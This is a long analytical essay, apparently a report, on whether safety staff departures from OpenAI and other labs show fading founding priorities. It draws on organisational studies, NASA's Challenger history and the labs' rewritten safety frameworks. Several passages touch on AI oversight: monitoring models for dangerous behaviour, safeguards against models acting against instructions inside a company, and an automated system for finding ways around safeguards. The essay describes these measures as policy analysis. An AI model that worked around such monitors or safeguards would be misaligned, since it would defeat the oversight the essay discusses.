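
Some people leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Thariq, who had worked on the programming tool Claude Code for more than a year, left Anthropic in October 2026 to take a break and praised its mission, according to EconoTimes' *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year* (2026). Tom Blomfield joined in July 2026 to work on computing power and had left by late November, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026). Any company of 5,300 people can expect a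 few such exits.

Safety staff may also stay because they have nowhere better to go. A worried researcher at OpenAI could move to Anthropic, keep a similar salary and work with former colleagues. A worried researcher at Anthropic would have to join a lab they probably trust less, or leave frontier research, as Sharma did. The same level of disappointment would therefore lead more people to leave OpenAI than Anthropic.

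Money probably also kept some employees from leaving before the listing. They could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’: Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). As they become free to sell the rest, many will be able to afford to leave, and departures will probably rise even if the company's priorities don't change.

Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that employees, many of whom joined for the safety mission, might leave if they came to feel that the company was not living up to it. The prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors covering almost everything that could go wrong, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects this to happen. But it shows that the company thinks its safety reputation helps it keep staff, which gives it a commercial reason to preserve the imprint.

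### Whether OpenAI's loss was a transfer

Some of the people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic. Leike followed Anthropic's founders there in May 2024 and Schulman did so that August, as did less famous members of Superalignment such as Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns. Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on mental health and safety, joined in January 2026. Fewer people moved the other way, but Scandinaro left Anthropic the next month to run Preparedness at OpenAI. Schulman left Anthropic after only about half a year for Thinking Machines Lab.

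In the earlier example, a lab has 100 people, 20 of whom put safety first. If ten of those 20 leave and start a new lab, the first lab's imprint has decayed, but by headcount the field has lost nothing, because the two labs together still have 20 safety-minded people out of 100.

An imprint is by definition a feature of an organisation, so the loss of safety staff to a rival counts as decay at OpenAI. Ten people who leave can no longer object at its product meetings, vote with their colleagues in a crisis or train new recruits. But their move does not support the broader claim that founding concerns tend to die out as an industry matures. Those concerns may instead move to new companies, where the people who hold them have more power than before.

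OpenAI also replaced some of the safety staff it lost, so any decline in its safety work was not steady. It hired Leike at the start of 2021, just after Amodei's group left, and set up the Superalignment team two years later.

Early influence over people at OpenAI seems to have lasted better than early influence over the organisation itself. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Karnofsky, took a seat on the board. His influence through the board ended when he gave up the seat in 2021. But the relationships and ideas of that period mostly stayed with people, many of whom went to Anthropic. Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic in 2025.

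Zarkesh argues, however, that Anthropic sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. If he is right, the safety researchers who left OpenAI made it less cautious both by leaving and by competing with it. Amodei's defence is that rivals gradually adopt the leading lab's safety methods, which he calls a race to the top. Some evidence supports this, as OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its first policy of the same kind, but OpenAI may already have been working on its own document.

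Anthropic's founders had lost faith in OpenAI, and the company may well have acquired their distrust as a lasting trait. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic needs a low opinion of its rivals, and of Altman in particular, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify its own speed. This distrust would fit Marquis and Tilcsik's definition at least as well as a concern for safety does, because it reflects the conditions of 2021 and has persisted although much else has changed. It may now make it harder for the two labs to agree on a slowdown.

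### Closures at companies not founded on safety

Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta were not founded out of concern about AI, yet all four lost or closed teams that worked on its harms. These teams mostly studied bias, privacy and misinformation, not how people might lose control of very powerful systems, so they are only roughly comparable to OpenAI's safety teams.

The earliest case was a dispute over research at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI group, which had about a dozen members. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names, because the paper did not meet its publication standards. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell for moving confidential documents out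 of the company. The reasons resemble those OpenAI gave for its October 2026 dismissals, and colleagues found them just as hard to believe.

Google kept the group and put its work under another executive, Marian Croak, who announced that spring that the company would expand its AI ethics research staff to 200. This growth came after Google had lost its best-known critics, who had worked in the same area. A staff count would have shown an improvement, though it is doubtful that the larger organisation was as free to criticise Google's products.

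In November 2022, a week after buying Twitter, Elon Musk dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees, including all but one member of the machine-learning ethics team led by Rumman Chowdhury. His stated reason was that the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had about two dozen engineers and ethicists, and said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 it also split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that builds its generative AI products. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of the technology, and OpenAI later gave a similar reason for merging its safety and research work.

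Microsoft's case is the most useful for the argument because the newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a manager explaining why the company cut its Ethics and Society team. The team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020 and helped engineers apply the company's principles to its products. In October 2022, Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved the others to product teams. The manager told the team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft closed the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people doing this work across its products.

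Three companies that were not founded with a safety mission closed four teams in fourteen months, from September 2022 to November 2023. OpenAI's closures began six months later. The prediction that such companies would have only ordinary closures is hard to reject, because two of the four came with mass layoffs and there is no agreed number of closures that would be too many. But the prediction also implied that their closures would look different from OpenAI's, and they do not, since the teams were similar in size and the companies gave similar reasons for closing them.

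Commercial pressure from AI probably did cause the loss at Microsoft, so commercialisation can evidently close a safety team at a company that had no founding imprint to lose. Step 4 of the argument could therefore be right about the cause even if the closures are unrelated to how a company began.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders worried about AI from the start, and the company came under heavy commercial pressure after ChatGPT was released. In April 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which now builds the company's commercial models. If founding priorities fade, DeepMind's safety staff should have shrunk.

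The leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024, nearly doubling in about twenty months. That same month, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the equivalent group at OpenAI had shrunk by almost half. Both companies were racing to sell chatbots, so commercial pressure alone cannot explain the difference.

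The growth figures come from managers who wanted to recruit, and they don't show how much attention anyone paid to the team's advice. Google DeepMind also grew when the two research groups merged, so the safety team's share of staff may have fallen even as its size increased. Google's best-known departure in this period was Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, who left in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He was not on the safety staff, and he said Google had acted very responsibly.

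Musk had warned about AI for a decade when he founded xAI with eleven others in 2023, and he argued that a maximally curious AI would want to preserve humanity. The company started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that legal commitment by May 2024. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. By that February, six of the twelve founders had left, mostly without any public complaint about safety, and Musk had merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX.

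A founder's fear of AI therefore does not guarantee that it will shape the company. xAI seems never to have built a safety organisation large enough to decline. Its example also shows that many founders leave a lab for reasons other than safety, so a list of departed OpenAI founders is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Commercialisation and the rival explanations

OpenAI's commercial milestones and its losses of safety staff can easily look like cause and effect when one sets them side by side.

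| Date | Commercial milestone at OpenAI | Safety staff and teams around that time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | No well-known departures |
| June 2020 | First commercial product, paid access to GPT-3 | Amodei's group leaves from December |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | No well-known departures |
| January 2023 | Microsoft's $10 billion investment | OpenAI creates Superalignment and Preparedness later in the year |
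| October 2024 | Raises $6.6 billion at a value of $157 billion | AGI Readiness closes and Brundage leaves |
| March 2025 | Funding round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank | Candela steps down as head of Preparedness |
| October 2025 | Restructuring removes the cap on returns | Mission Alignment closes a few months later |
| February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Hitzig resigns |

The match between these events and OpenAI's milestones is much weaker than it looks, because there have been so many milestones. The six from ChatGPT onwards, each counted as the month it happened plus the next five, cover 29 of the 48 months from November 2022 to October 2026. An event at a random date would therefore have a 60 percent chance of falling in one of these periods. Of the six main events (the three undisputed team closures, the July 2026 merger, the reported end of Preparedness and the October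 2026 dismissals), four did, compared with 3.6 expected by chance.

Only Hitzig named the milestone as the reason for resigning. The largest wave of departures, in the spring and summer of 2024, doesn't match the timing of the milestones well. It began about a year after Microsoft's investment and was mostly over before the next big funding round.

The board conflict of November 2023 is a much better fit for that wave. Sutskever lost his influence because of the conflict, and Kokotajlo said its outcome settled his decision to leave. Anthropic and Google DeepMind faced the same market in 2024 but had no such conflict, and neither had an exodus. This is the best evidence that the conflict, and not commercialisation by itself, led dissatisfied staff to resign.

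The two causes, commercialisation and the board conflict, overlap. Many of the employees who made the board give way by threatening to leave had shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. In a nonprofit without equity or a large commercial partner, the directors might have won. So commercialisation may have determined the outcome of the conflict, even if the conflict explains when people left. The conflict also can't be the whole explanation, because it happened three years after Amodei's group left and had mostly faded as a reason by 2026.

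Cost cutting explains Twitter's closure and part of Microsoft's. It does not apply to OpenAI, which was hiring quickly throughout.

Poaching helps explain where people went. Until 2021, someone who wanted to study the safety of the most advanced language models had few alternatives to OpenAI, but by 2024 they could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or start a well-funded company of their own. These options would have led more people to leave even if a company's priorities had stayed the same. Yet OpenAI lost far more of its AGI safety staff in 2024 than Google DeepMind seems to have lost, although rivals could recruit from both. Something inside OpenAI probably made people want to leave, and competition for staff made it easier.

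Disputes over research direction are the hardest cause to separate from fading priorities. The dispute over Gebru's paper, Amodei's wish to pursue his own vision and OpenAI's turn from theoretical work towards tests of current models all involved disagreement about which research was worth doing. A company can change its research agenda in good faith because the old one has stopped producing results. Those who opposed the change and those who supported it may then sincerely disagree about whether it shows a loss of concern for safety.

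On this evidence, step 4 is at best half right. Commercial pressure hurt safety teams at Microsoft and probably at OpenAI, but Google DeepMind's safety group grew under similar pressure, and Anthropic's founders and safety leaders stayed through much faster growth. Commercialisation seems to do the most damage where the people who defend safety work have already been weakened, for example by losing a fight for control or by a manager who wants their staff for a product.

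Anthropic may be at an earlier stage. OpenAI's wave of safety departures came about eighteen months after ChatGPT, and Anthropic's steepest growth began in late 2025 and 2026, so a similar delay would put its departures in 2027 or 2028. By then employees will also be free to sell more of their shares. If they leave because they are rich, departures should rise by about the same proportion among product engineers and salespeople as among safety researchers. If safety staff leave at a clearly higher rate than their colleagues and say that the company has changed, Anthropic will go from being the best evidence against step 4 to the best evidence for it.

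## What studies of other organisations show about turnover and founding priorities

Anyone who reads departures as a sign of fading priorities is assuming that changing a company's founding priorities makes people leave. There are too few frontier labs to test that assumption, but in the 1990s researchers at Stanford University tested a similar one on more than a hundred young technology companies in Silicon Valley.

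### The founders' employment models

In 1994, the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies began visiting firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology, most of them no more than ten years old. The researchers asked a founder of each firm what model of organisation he or she had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present.

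The founders differed in what they thought would keep employees at the firm, what they looked for when hiring, and how they planned to control the work. Their answers could combine in 36 ways, but about 70 percent of founders matched or nearly matched one of five combinations. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) treats these five as the basic employment models.

| Model | What keeps employees | What the founder hires for | How the firm controls work | Share of founders |
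|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for a specific task | Colleagues and company culture | 34% |
| Commitment | Emotional attachment to the company | Fit with its values | Colleagues and company culture | 13% |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for a specific task | Direct oversight by the boss | 7% |
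| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for a specific task | Formal procedures | 6% |

These models had lasting effects. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an early report on about 100 of the firms, found that the founder's model influenced which personnel policies a firm adopted, when it adopted them, and how soon it appointed a full-time human resources manager. Later work on the same firms found that the founder's model predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had years afterwards, while the current chief executive's model did not. This makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit how the company turned out.

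### Turnover after a change of model

For the 2001 paper, Baron and colleagues compared each founder's answers with those of the chief executive in 1994 or 1995, and counted how many of the three dimensions (attachment, hiring and control) had changed at each firm. They had yearly turnover figures for 101 firms between 1991 and 1995, and on average a firm lost 13 percent of its staff each year. More than half of the firms had changed on at least one dimension.

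Firms that had changed more lost more people. The researchers' simplest equation predicts yearly turnover of about 7 percent at a firm that kept its founder's model, 11 percent at one that changed on one dimension, 15 percent for two and 21 percent for all three. The gap between no change and complete change is therefore about 14 percentage points. The paper mistakenly reports 3.92 points. The equation predicts the square root of turnover, and the researchers squared the difference between two square roots instead of squaring each one before subtracting. The effect shrank by about a fifth when they allowed for the firm's age, size, funding and industry and for the particular models involved, but it remained clear.

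Turnover also depended on the kind of change. It was especially high in firms that gave up a commitment or star model without adopting another coherent one, while a move from the engineering model to bureaucracy was less disruptive. Some of the finer comparisons rely on a single firm. For example, only one firm went from a star model to bureaucracy.

Turnover also rose when a firm replaced its chief executive, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for changes of model. New leaders seem to have driven employees away mainly by changing the terms under which those employees had joined. Employees may have reacted worse when the original chief executive made the change, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers suggest that a founder who stays constantly reminds employees how far the company has strayed.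 If they are right, keeping a founder in charge does not protect a lab from departures.

Long-serving staff seem to have left in the greatest numbers. For each dimension on which a firm had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was 5.1 points higher, even among firms with similar recent turnover. The figures support what the researchers call "old guard disenchantment" over the opposite possibility they had considered, that recent recruits would leave fastest because they had joined expecting the old model.

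This is the study's closest evidence of selective attrition, but it is indirect. The firms did not report who had left, so the researchers inferred it from who remained. They also measured employees' tenure rather than their beliefs. An early employee might have left out of loyalty to the founder's ideas or because the new procedures were tiresome.

The researchers also could not tell when a firm had changed its model, so high turnover might have come first and prompted the change. They searched their interviews for any firm that had changed its model because too many people were leaving, and found none. Many people did, however, describe cultural changes as divisive.

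### Company failure after a change of model

A follow-up study by Hannan, Baron and colleagues, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006), established the order of events more clearly. It tracked 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. The researchers counted a firm as failed if it closed, vanished, or was sold in circumstances that industry analysts and reporters described as a failure. They had recorded any change of model before a firm failed, so the failure could not have caused the change.

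At any given time, a firm that had changed its model was about three times as likely to fail as a similar firm that had not. This estimate is imprecise because few firms failed, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 9 times. Bringing in an outsider as chief executive without changing the model had no clear effect on failure.

Hannan and colleagues conclude that a company's employment model is closer to the core of its identity than its leader is. They may be right, but their study does not show that replacing a chief executive is harmless. Only 18 firms had brought in an outside chief executive and kept their model, and the results for those firms are compatible with anything from a sixth of the normal risk of failure to almost five times the normal risk.

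Changing its founding model did not make a firm noticeably less likely to go public. But among the 42 firms that went public during the study, market value then grew about 5 percentage points a month more slowly at those that had changed their model under existing leadership. Going public is therefore poor evidence that a company has recovered from such a change.

### How far the Stanford findings apply to AI labs

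The Stanford findings make it more plausible that departures can be a sign that a company's founding imprint has changed. People join a young company with some idea of what it is like, and more of them leave when it changes. Conditions were also similar to those at AI labs today. Hannan and colleagues note that skilled staff in Silicon Valley lost almost nothing by leaving a firm because so many other firms wanted to hire them.

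The argument about AI labs infers a change in priorities from departures, which is much less reliable than predicting departures from a change in priorities. Based on the figures in the 2001 paper, changes of model account for only about a tenth of the variation in turnover. Many firms lost a lot of people without changing their model, or changed it and lost few. High turnover at a single company is therefore only modest evidence that its founding model has changed.

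The rates help with step 3 of the argument, that the labs' losses exceed ordinary turnover. By Kokotajlo's estimate, OpenAI's AGI safety group lost about 47 percent of its members in 2024, more than twice the yearly rate predicted for a firm that changed its model completely. However, the Stanford figures cover whole firms, and turnover varies more in a group of 30. People also noticed this group because it had lost so many members, and any large company probably has some small group with high turnover in a given year.

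A more basic problem is that the Stanford researchers studied employment, not safety. A company could stop caring whether its products are dangerous without changing how it hires and manages people, and the study gives no reason to expect departures in that case. It does give reason to expect them if a company keeps every safety rule but turns from a loose group of researchers into a bureaucracy.

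This suggests another explanation for some of OpenAI's departures. In 2015 OpenAI resembled a star company. It hired elite researchers, gave them a great deal of freedom, and relied on its mission to make up for lower pay. By 2019 it was offering equity, and it later added managers, product schedules and stricter confidentiality rules. The Stanford results suggest that long-serving staff would leave after such changes to the employment model even if the company's concern for safety had stayed the same. If these changes fully explained the departures, early employees in every department should have left at similar rates. If safety staff left faster than colleagues who had joined at the same time, there must be another cause as well.

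### Imprints that outlasted their founders

Some founding traits survive after nearly everyone who brought them has left. At the Stanford firms' average turnover rate, about a quarter of a company's staff would remain after ten years. Yet the strong cultures in *Set in Stone* lasted about that long, and stable differences between firms explained most of the variation in culture. *Set in Stone* attributes these differences to the founding period, but other stable features, such as a company's location, could also contribute. If a culture lasts while most of the staff changes, newcomers must be learning it or arriving with it.

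The social venture that De Cuyper and colleagues studied shows how this can happen. De Cuyper's 2016 thesis, *Doing Good while Making Profit*, which contains an earlier version of the research, identifies the venture as The People's Supermarket. This food cooperative opened in May 2010 to sell local produce and bring a city neighbourhood together, and all three of its founders left early.

The shop's social purpose attracted new members who already believed in it. They brought their own ideas of what a social venture should be, discussed them with one another and applied them to the shop's daily business. The founding imprint could therefore last even though its function changed.

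De Cuyper chose the supermarket because it was an extreme case. It had few managers and gave every member a vote, so ordinary members had unusual power to preserve what they cared about. AI labs also attract people through their mission, but their safety staff cannot outvote the chief executive.

The optics firm Zeiss preserved founding traits for much longer. Becker used the company's archives to follow it from 1846 to 1990, and found traces of the founder and his partner Abbe in its structure, its products and the way people behaved there. The two men passed on their ideas through early decisions, teaching, personal example and formal rules. Abbe, who died in 1905, also wrote a statute for the foundation that came to own the company. Its rules, which could remain in force after his death, included a limit on the highest salaries, set at a multiple of the average worker's pay.

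The effect of departures on an imprint depends on how it is passed on. Teaching and example require people who know the old ways and have the standing to demonstrate them, so they suffer as soon as experienced staff leave. An early decision about ownership or a written statute stays in force until somebody changes it. A lab that passed on its safety culture mostly from senior researchers to junior ones would therefore lose more of it from the same number of departures than a lab that had written it into its statutes.

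The supermarket and Zeiss show that an imprint can survive the loss of its founders, but not how often this happens. Researchers interested in how imprints last naturally choose organisations where one did last, and a company whose founders' ideas disappeared within a few years is unlikely to be the subject of a long-term study.

High turnover can even be a sign that an imprint has survived. Burton and Beckman (2007), in *Leaving a Legacy*, studied senior posts in young Silicon Valley firms and argued that the first person to hold a post shapes it around their own experience. Successors tended to leave sooner when the first holder had an unusual background for the job, because the company had come to expect a rare combination of skills. This could help explain why OpenAI's Preparedness team kept changing leaders. Its first head, Mądry, was a professor who studied the reliability of AI models,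 and a post designed for someone with that background may be hard for a manager to fill. If so, the leaders changed partly because the original idea of the job had lasted.

### NASA's safety staff before the Challenger accident

NASA is a clearer example of an organisation whose safety work declined along with its safety staff. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape. The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, titled a chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". The commission found that NASA had an extensive safety organisation during the Apollo moon programme, but that it had since become ineffective.

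The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency and had a staff of 20. The Rogers Commission found that one of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth of his time on its flight safety. It also found that the number of safety and quality staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had decreased as flights increased. The shuttle flew four times in 1983 and nine times in 1985.

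According to figures that Senator Al Gore made public in the spring of 1986, NASA had cut its quality staff by about 70 percent since 1970, while its whole workforce had shrunk by roughly a third in the years after Apollo. The share of staff checking the work had therefore fallen by more than half.

NASA lost these staff mostly through budget decisions spread over many years, with no wave of public resignations to alert outsiders. A lab could likewise weaken its safety work by leaving posts empty or giving safety staff other duties, and anyone who followed only announced departures would miss it.

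The cuts do not fully explain the accident. On a call the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, warned NASA that the cold might damage the seals, and their own managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. A larger safety staff might not have helped if managers had still excluded it from the decision. The commission also criticised Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center for placing their safety offices under the organisations those offices were meant to check. OpenAI's 2026 merger of safety and research may have the same weakness.

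Part of the care that NASA took during Apollo and later lost dated from 1967, nine years after its founding in 1958. The agency greatly strengthened its safety organisation that year, after a fire killed three astronauts during a test. Superalignment was similarly a late addition at OpenAI.

### When an imprint moves into rules and routines

A founding concern can outlive the people who first held it if the organisation turns it into a habit. Hannan and colleagues trace this idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who described how a visionary leader's beliefs can become part of an organisation through tradition, formal rules and standard procedures. Employees who never met the founders can then carry out their wishes without sharing their beliefs. The departure of true believers matters less at that point, and the organisation may no longer need them because their work succeeded.

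A written rule alone does not show that this has happened. In July 1985, after finding serious damage to a seal on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a formal launch constraint on the booster joint. The shuttle was not supposed to fly until engineers solved the problem or someone with authority waived the constraint. The constraint was still in force on the morning of the Challenger accident, but the manager of the booster programme at Marshall had waived it for each later flight, including that one.

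Exceptions are therefore better evidence than rules of whether a founding concern has lasted. If the concern has become routine, managers will rarely make exceptions, will have to justify them to someone with no stake in the schedule, and will sometimes be refused, even when the organisation loses something it wanted. If the concern is fading, exceptions will become easier to get and eventually automatic, as they did at Marshall, even though the text of the rule stays the same.

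When someone leaves a safety post, the successor's powers matter as well as whether the post is filled. If the successor can advise but not object, the founding priority probably still depended on the person who left. Routines also need people with enough time and knowledge to carry them out. NASA kept its procedures for reporting problems, but the Rogers Commission found that Marshall Space Flight Center had done little or no analysis of trends in damage to the shuttle's booster seals, so each flight's results looked less alarming than the whole series would have.

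Dates can help show whether the departures were a cause or a symptom of the rule weakening. If exceptions became more common only after the safety staff left, their departure probably weakened the rule. If exceptions were already increasing, the staff may have left because they saw the rule failing, and persuading them to stay would not have repaired it. A company can tell which came first if it records each exception, its date and who approved it.

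## Computing power, written rules and release decisions as evidence of priorities

A company can keep all its safety staff and ignore their advice, or close a safety team and still follow the rules the team wrote, so staff numbers do not show how much safety influences its decisions. The resources a company gives to safety, its written commitments and what it gives up by delaying a model are more direct evidence of its priorities, although they attract less attention than a resignation.

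### The 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, in practice access to the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Every team at a lab competes for it, so the pledge seemed a substantial commitment.

The six people who spoke to Kahn all said the team never received anything close to that share. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its computing budget, but the company's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

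One source said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could prove after ten months that OpenAI had broken its promise. But OpenAI closed the team, so the team could not receive the fourth year's share.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it would have later. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power in the first year and triples that amount each year, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. A pledge of 20 units spread over the whole period would be 0.5 percent of that total, and 20 units every year would be 2 percent. OpenAI could have kept its pledge in full while safety's share of its computing power fell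 steeply.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board conflict of November 2023, which fits the idea that the priority faded. The sixth said the team had lacked computing power from the start. If so, OpenAI had failed to act on the pledge even before the conflict, and its commitment was weaker to begin with.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Although OpenAI's 2023 promise also involved a figure of about 20 percent, the new estimate leaves out safety research and most training, so it does not show that OpenAI eventually kept that promise.

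But monitoring automatically gets more resources as OpenAI runs its models more, so it is better protected than a research team that has to ask for chips every quarter. Like the work of the teams that survived longest, monitoring concerns models that OpenAI already has.

### What OpenAI removed from its mission statement

Nonprofits in the United States describe their mission in an annual tax return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, printed the wording from each of OpenAI's returns. Until 2020, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", and in 2021 it said its goal was to develop such technology and deploy it responsibly. For 2022 and 2023, its stated mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the 2024 return, released in November 2025, the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no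 mention of safety.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, took it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranked profit above the safety of its products. He also warned that it would be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentioned it. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

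The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The word appeared in the mission statement on only two tax returns, and the new wording closely follows the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which contained the company's firmest early promises on safety. Ebrahim's point about accountability still holds, because the tax return lacks the specific commitments that follow the mission in the Charter.

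OpenAI also deleted the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from the same tax return, though it had appeared in every earlier one. The phrase described how the organisation was supposed to work, and it was no longer true by the time the tax return came out, because OpenAI had removed the cap on its investors' profits. This deletion is better evidence that a founding priority had faded, but that priority was independence from investors rather than safety.

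### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a document that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it completely in February 2026. The current text is *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table lists the main changes in the two rewrites.

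| Rewrite | Weakened or dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tracking of models' powers of persuasion; close tracking of nuclear and radiological risks; safety drills; full safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without them | No release of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards; limits on developing the most dangerous models; the board's power to reverse decisions | Separate tracking of AI that improves itself; safeguards against models that act against instructions inside the company; written reports on safeguards |
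| Anthropic, February 2026 | The promise to pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable; protection against theft of its models by states; a written safety case once models can do entry-level AI research | Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons; an officer responsible for the policy; anonymous reporting by staff; a yearly outside check on procedure | A risk report every three to six months; public but non-binding safety goals; outside review of some risk reports; an effort to match rivals' better safeguards at similar cost |

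OpenAI's change to its release rules was smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound. Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". But the old limit applied to a model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could already qualify if the protected version tested well. OpenAI now rates the model's abilities without safeguards and separately judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

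The clause about rivals did loosen the rules, because it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more careful than the rival, but OpenAI itself judges whether all these conditions are met.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, arguing that its harms did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had also put the argument to o3, an OpenAI model, and received the answer that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

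The revision was partly an improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the new version "totally inadequate" but clearly better than the old one, especially on the danger of misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. This praise is more credible because it came from a critic with high standards and little reason to flatter the company.

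The rewrite also dropped any mention of OpenAI's Preparedness team. Under the first version, the team was responsible for the technical work and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The second version assigns oversight to that group and the head of the safety organisation. When people began to argue in August 2026 about whether OpenAI had closed the team, the company's rules had not mentioned it for more than a year.

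Anthropic's original promise was firmer. PC Gamer quotes a passage in which the company accepted that its system of safety levels required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the promise had an exception from the beginning. A 2023 footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The next version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

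Anthropic had also made smaller changes before the rewrite. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats that its next security standard had to withstand, and about a week later it put that standard into force for the first time. Each change had a plausible technical reason, but Anthropic relaxed the first requirement after missing it and the second shortly before having to meet it.

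Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping the promise to pause. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

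Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They expect outsiders to learn more from the risk reports than before, although Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. Anthropic has met some of its non-binding goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, about three months early.

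Later versions have both strengthened and weakened oversight. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

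Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is probably the clearest case of a safety-minded lab weakening one of its own rules, and no wave of resignations came before it. Holden Karnofsky, who had funded OpenAI in 2017 partly to influence its approach to safety, led the rewrite. People who care about safety can evidently weaken a safety rule because they think it has become counterproductive. Anyone who measured Anthropic's priorities by how many such people it employed would have missed the change.

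It is hard to say whether Anthropic's priorities changed as well. Competition was already a reason not to pause in 2023, when the company made the promise. By 2026, keeping the promise was more likely to require a pause, because Anthropic's models were much closer to the thresholds.

### Testing time and release decisions

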